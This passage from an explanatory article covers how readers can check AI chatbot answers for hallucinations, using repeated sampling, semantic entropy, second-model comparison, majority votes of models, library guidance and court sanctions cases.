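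If the bridge in the example opened in 1934, the model that answered 1931 ten times was wrong every time and still received the best possible score. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that language models readily repeat the same wrong answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues measured how often this happens on seven sets of questions and tasks in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026). When a model hallucinated on a question, all its sampled answers fell into a single group 39% to 99% of the time, depending on the set.

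With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy was close to useless in these tests. Its AUC was between 48% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. The best of the thirteen methods on each set reached between 67% and 81%. Semantic entropy may have done poorly partly because Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers using a numerical measure of text similarity, which might put two long answers together even if they differ in one name or figure. This seems most likely in the financial summaries with easily confused names, where the 99% result came from.

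After a model invents a detail, it tends to show fewer signs of uncertainty in the false claims that follow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested small models and found that semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. If a reader finds one false claim in a long answer, the sentences after it deserve more suspicion, even if a detector has not marked them.

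Anyone can do a rough version of repeated sampling by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the model is probably guessing. If they agree, the reader has learned little. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 30% of the student comments that mentioned verification described going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. The other 70% described using something else, such as lecture slides or a textbook.

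### Asking a second model

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of multiple-choice results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

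A second model's agreement is weaker evidence when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and every question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 1% of questions and pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so only 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. They then agree on a right answer for 85% of questions and on a wrong one for 3%, so 3.4% of their shared answers are wrong. That is lower than the 10% error rate of one model alone, but well above the 0.4% for independent errors.

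Asking more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoted the best model on some questions, and the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the answer key.

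On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, but another model correctly answered about five in six of the questions it missed. Comparing models is therefore more useful for finding claims to check than for confirming them. A disagreement shows that a question needs to be checked against a source, but not which model is right.

A second system is more useful if it can search. The user can paste a single claim into a new conversation, which keeps the first answer out of the context, and ask for evidence on both sides with links. If asked about NATO's membership, the system would probably find that Sweden has joined. But it could also retrieve the page that caused the first system's error, in which case both answers would rest on one source. The user still has to open the links, which are the useful part of the reply.

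### Advice from libraries, companies and courts

Libraries' detailed advice on checking largely matches the procedure above. West Hills College's *How can I fact-check the information that ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs) give me?* tells students to check whether the link works and whether the page supports the claim, then search for the claim and scroll past the AI summary to the ordinary results. The University of Geneva's *Assess GenAI output using "lateral reading"* teaches students to repeat the process for each claim. CSUN advises students to use sources that people wrote.

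A dead link, or one that does not support the claim, is a reason to look for another source before rejecting the claim. West Hills College goes too far in considering such a claim probably hallucinated, because about half of all the answers in Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews were correct but not fully supported by their links. Better questions cannot eliminate hallucination, but in Mohammadi's pilot a single sentence of instructions almost stopped two models from making claims that their documents did not cover. Maguire therefore also goes too far in *What is an AI hallucination?*, a San Diego State University library page from April 2026, by maintaining that there is no evidence that better questions can solve the problem.

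AI companies usually put a short notice beside the chat window warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Because the notice applies equally to every answer, it doesn't help users choose which claims to check. Search tools that can attach the cited passage, such as Anthropic's, are more useful.

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for it, even if software helped write it, which is why *Mata v. Avianca* ended in sanctions. After *United States v. Farris*, lawyers also have good reason to check every quotation as well as the citations.

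### Answers that need little checking

Some answers are easy to check. If a model gives $x = 3$ as the solution to $2x + 3 = 11$, putting 3 back into the equation gives 9 instead of 11, so the answer is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten their own letter already knows what the letter should contain and can compare the two versions.

Running generated code is a partial check on it. This will expose a function that does not exist, but a program can run without errors and still produce the wrong total, so it helps to try it on a case with a known result, such as last month's accounts. A command that deletes files needs checking before anyone runs it, because the test itself could do the damage.

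Some answers need little checking because a mistake would do little harm, such as a suggestion for dinner or an answer used only to help with a search. If a chatbot suggests ten technical terms for a noise in a car engine and three are nonsense, the owner loses a minute on searches that find nothing. The other seven may lead to a repair manual that the owner would not have known how to look for.
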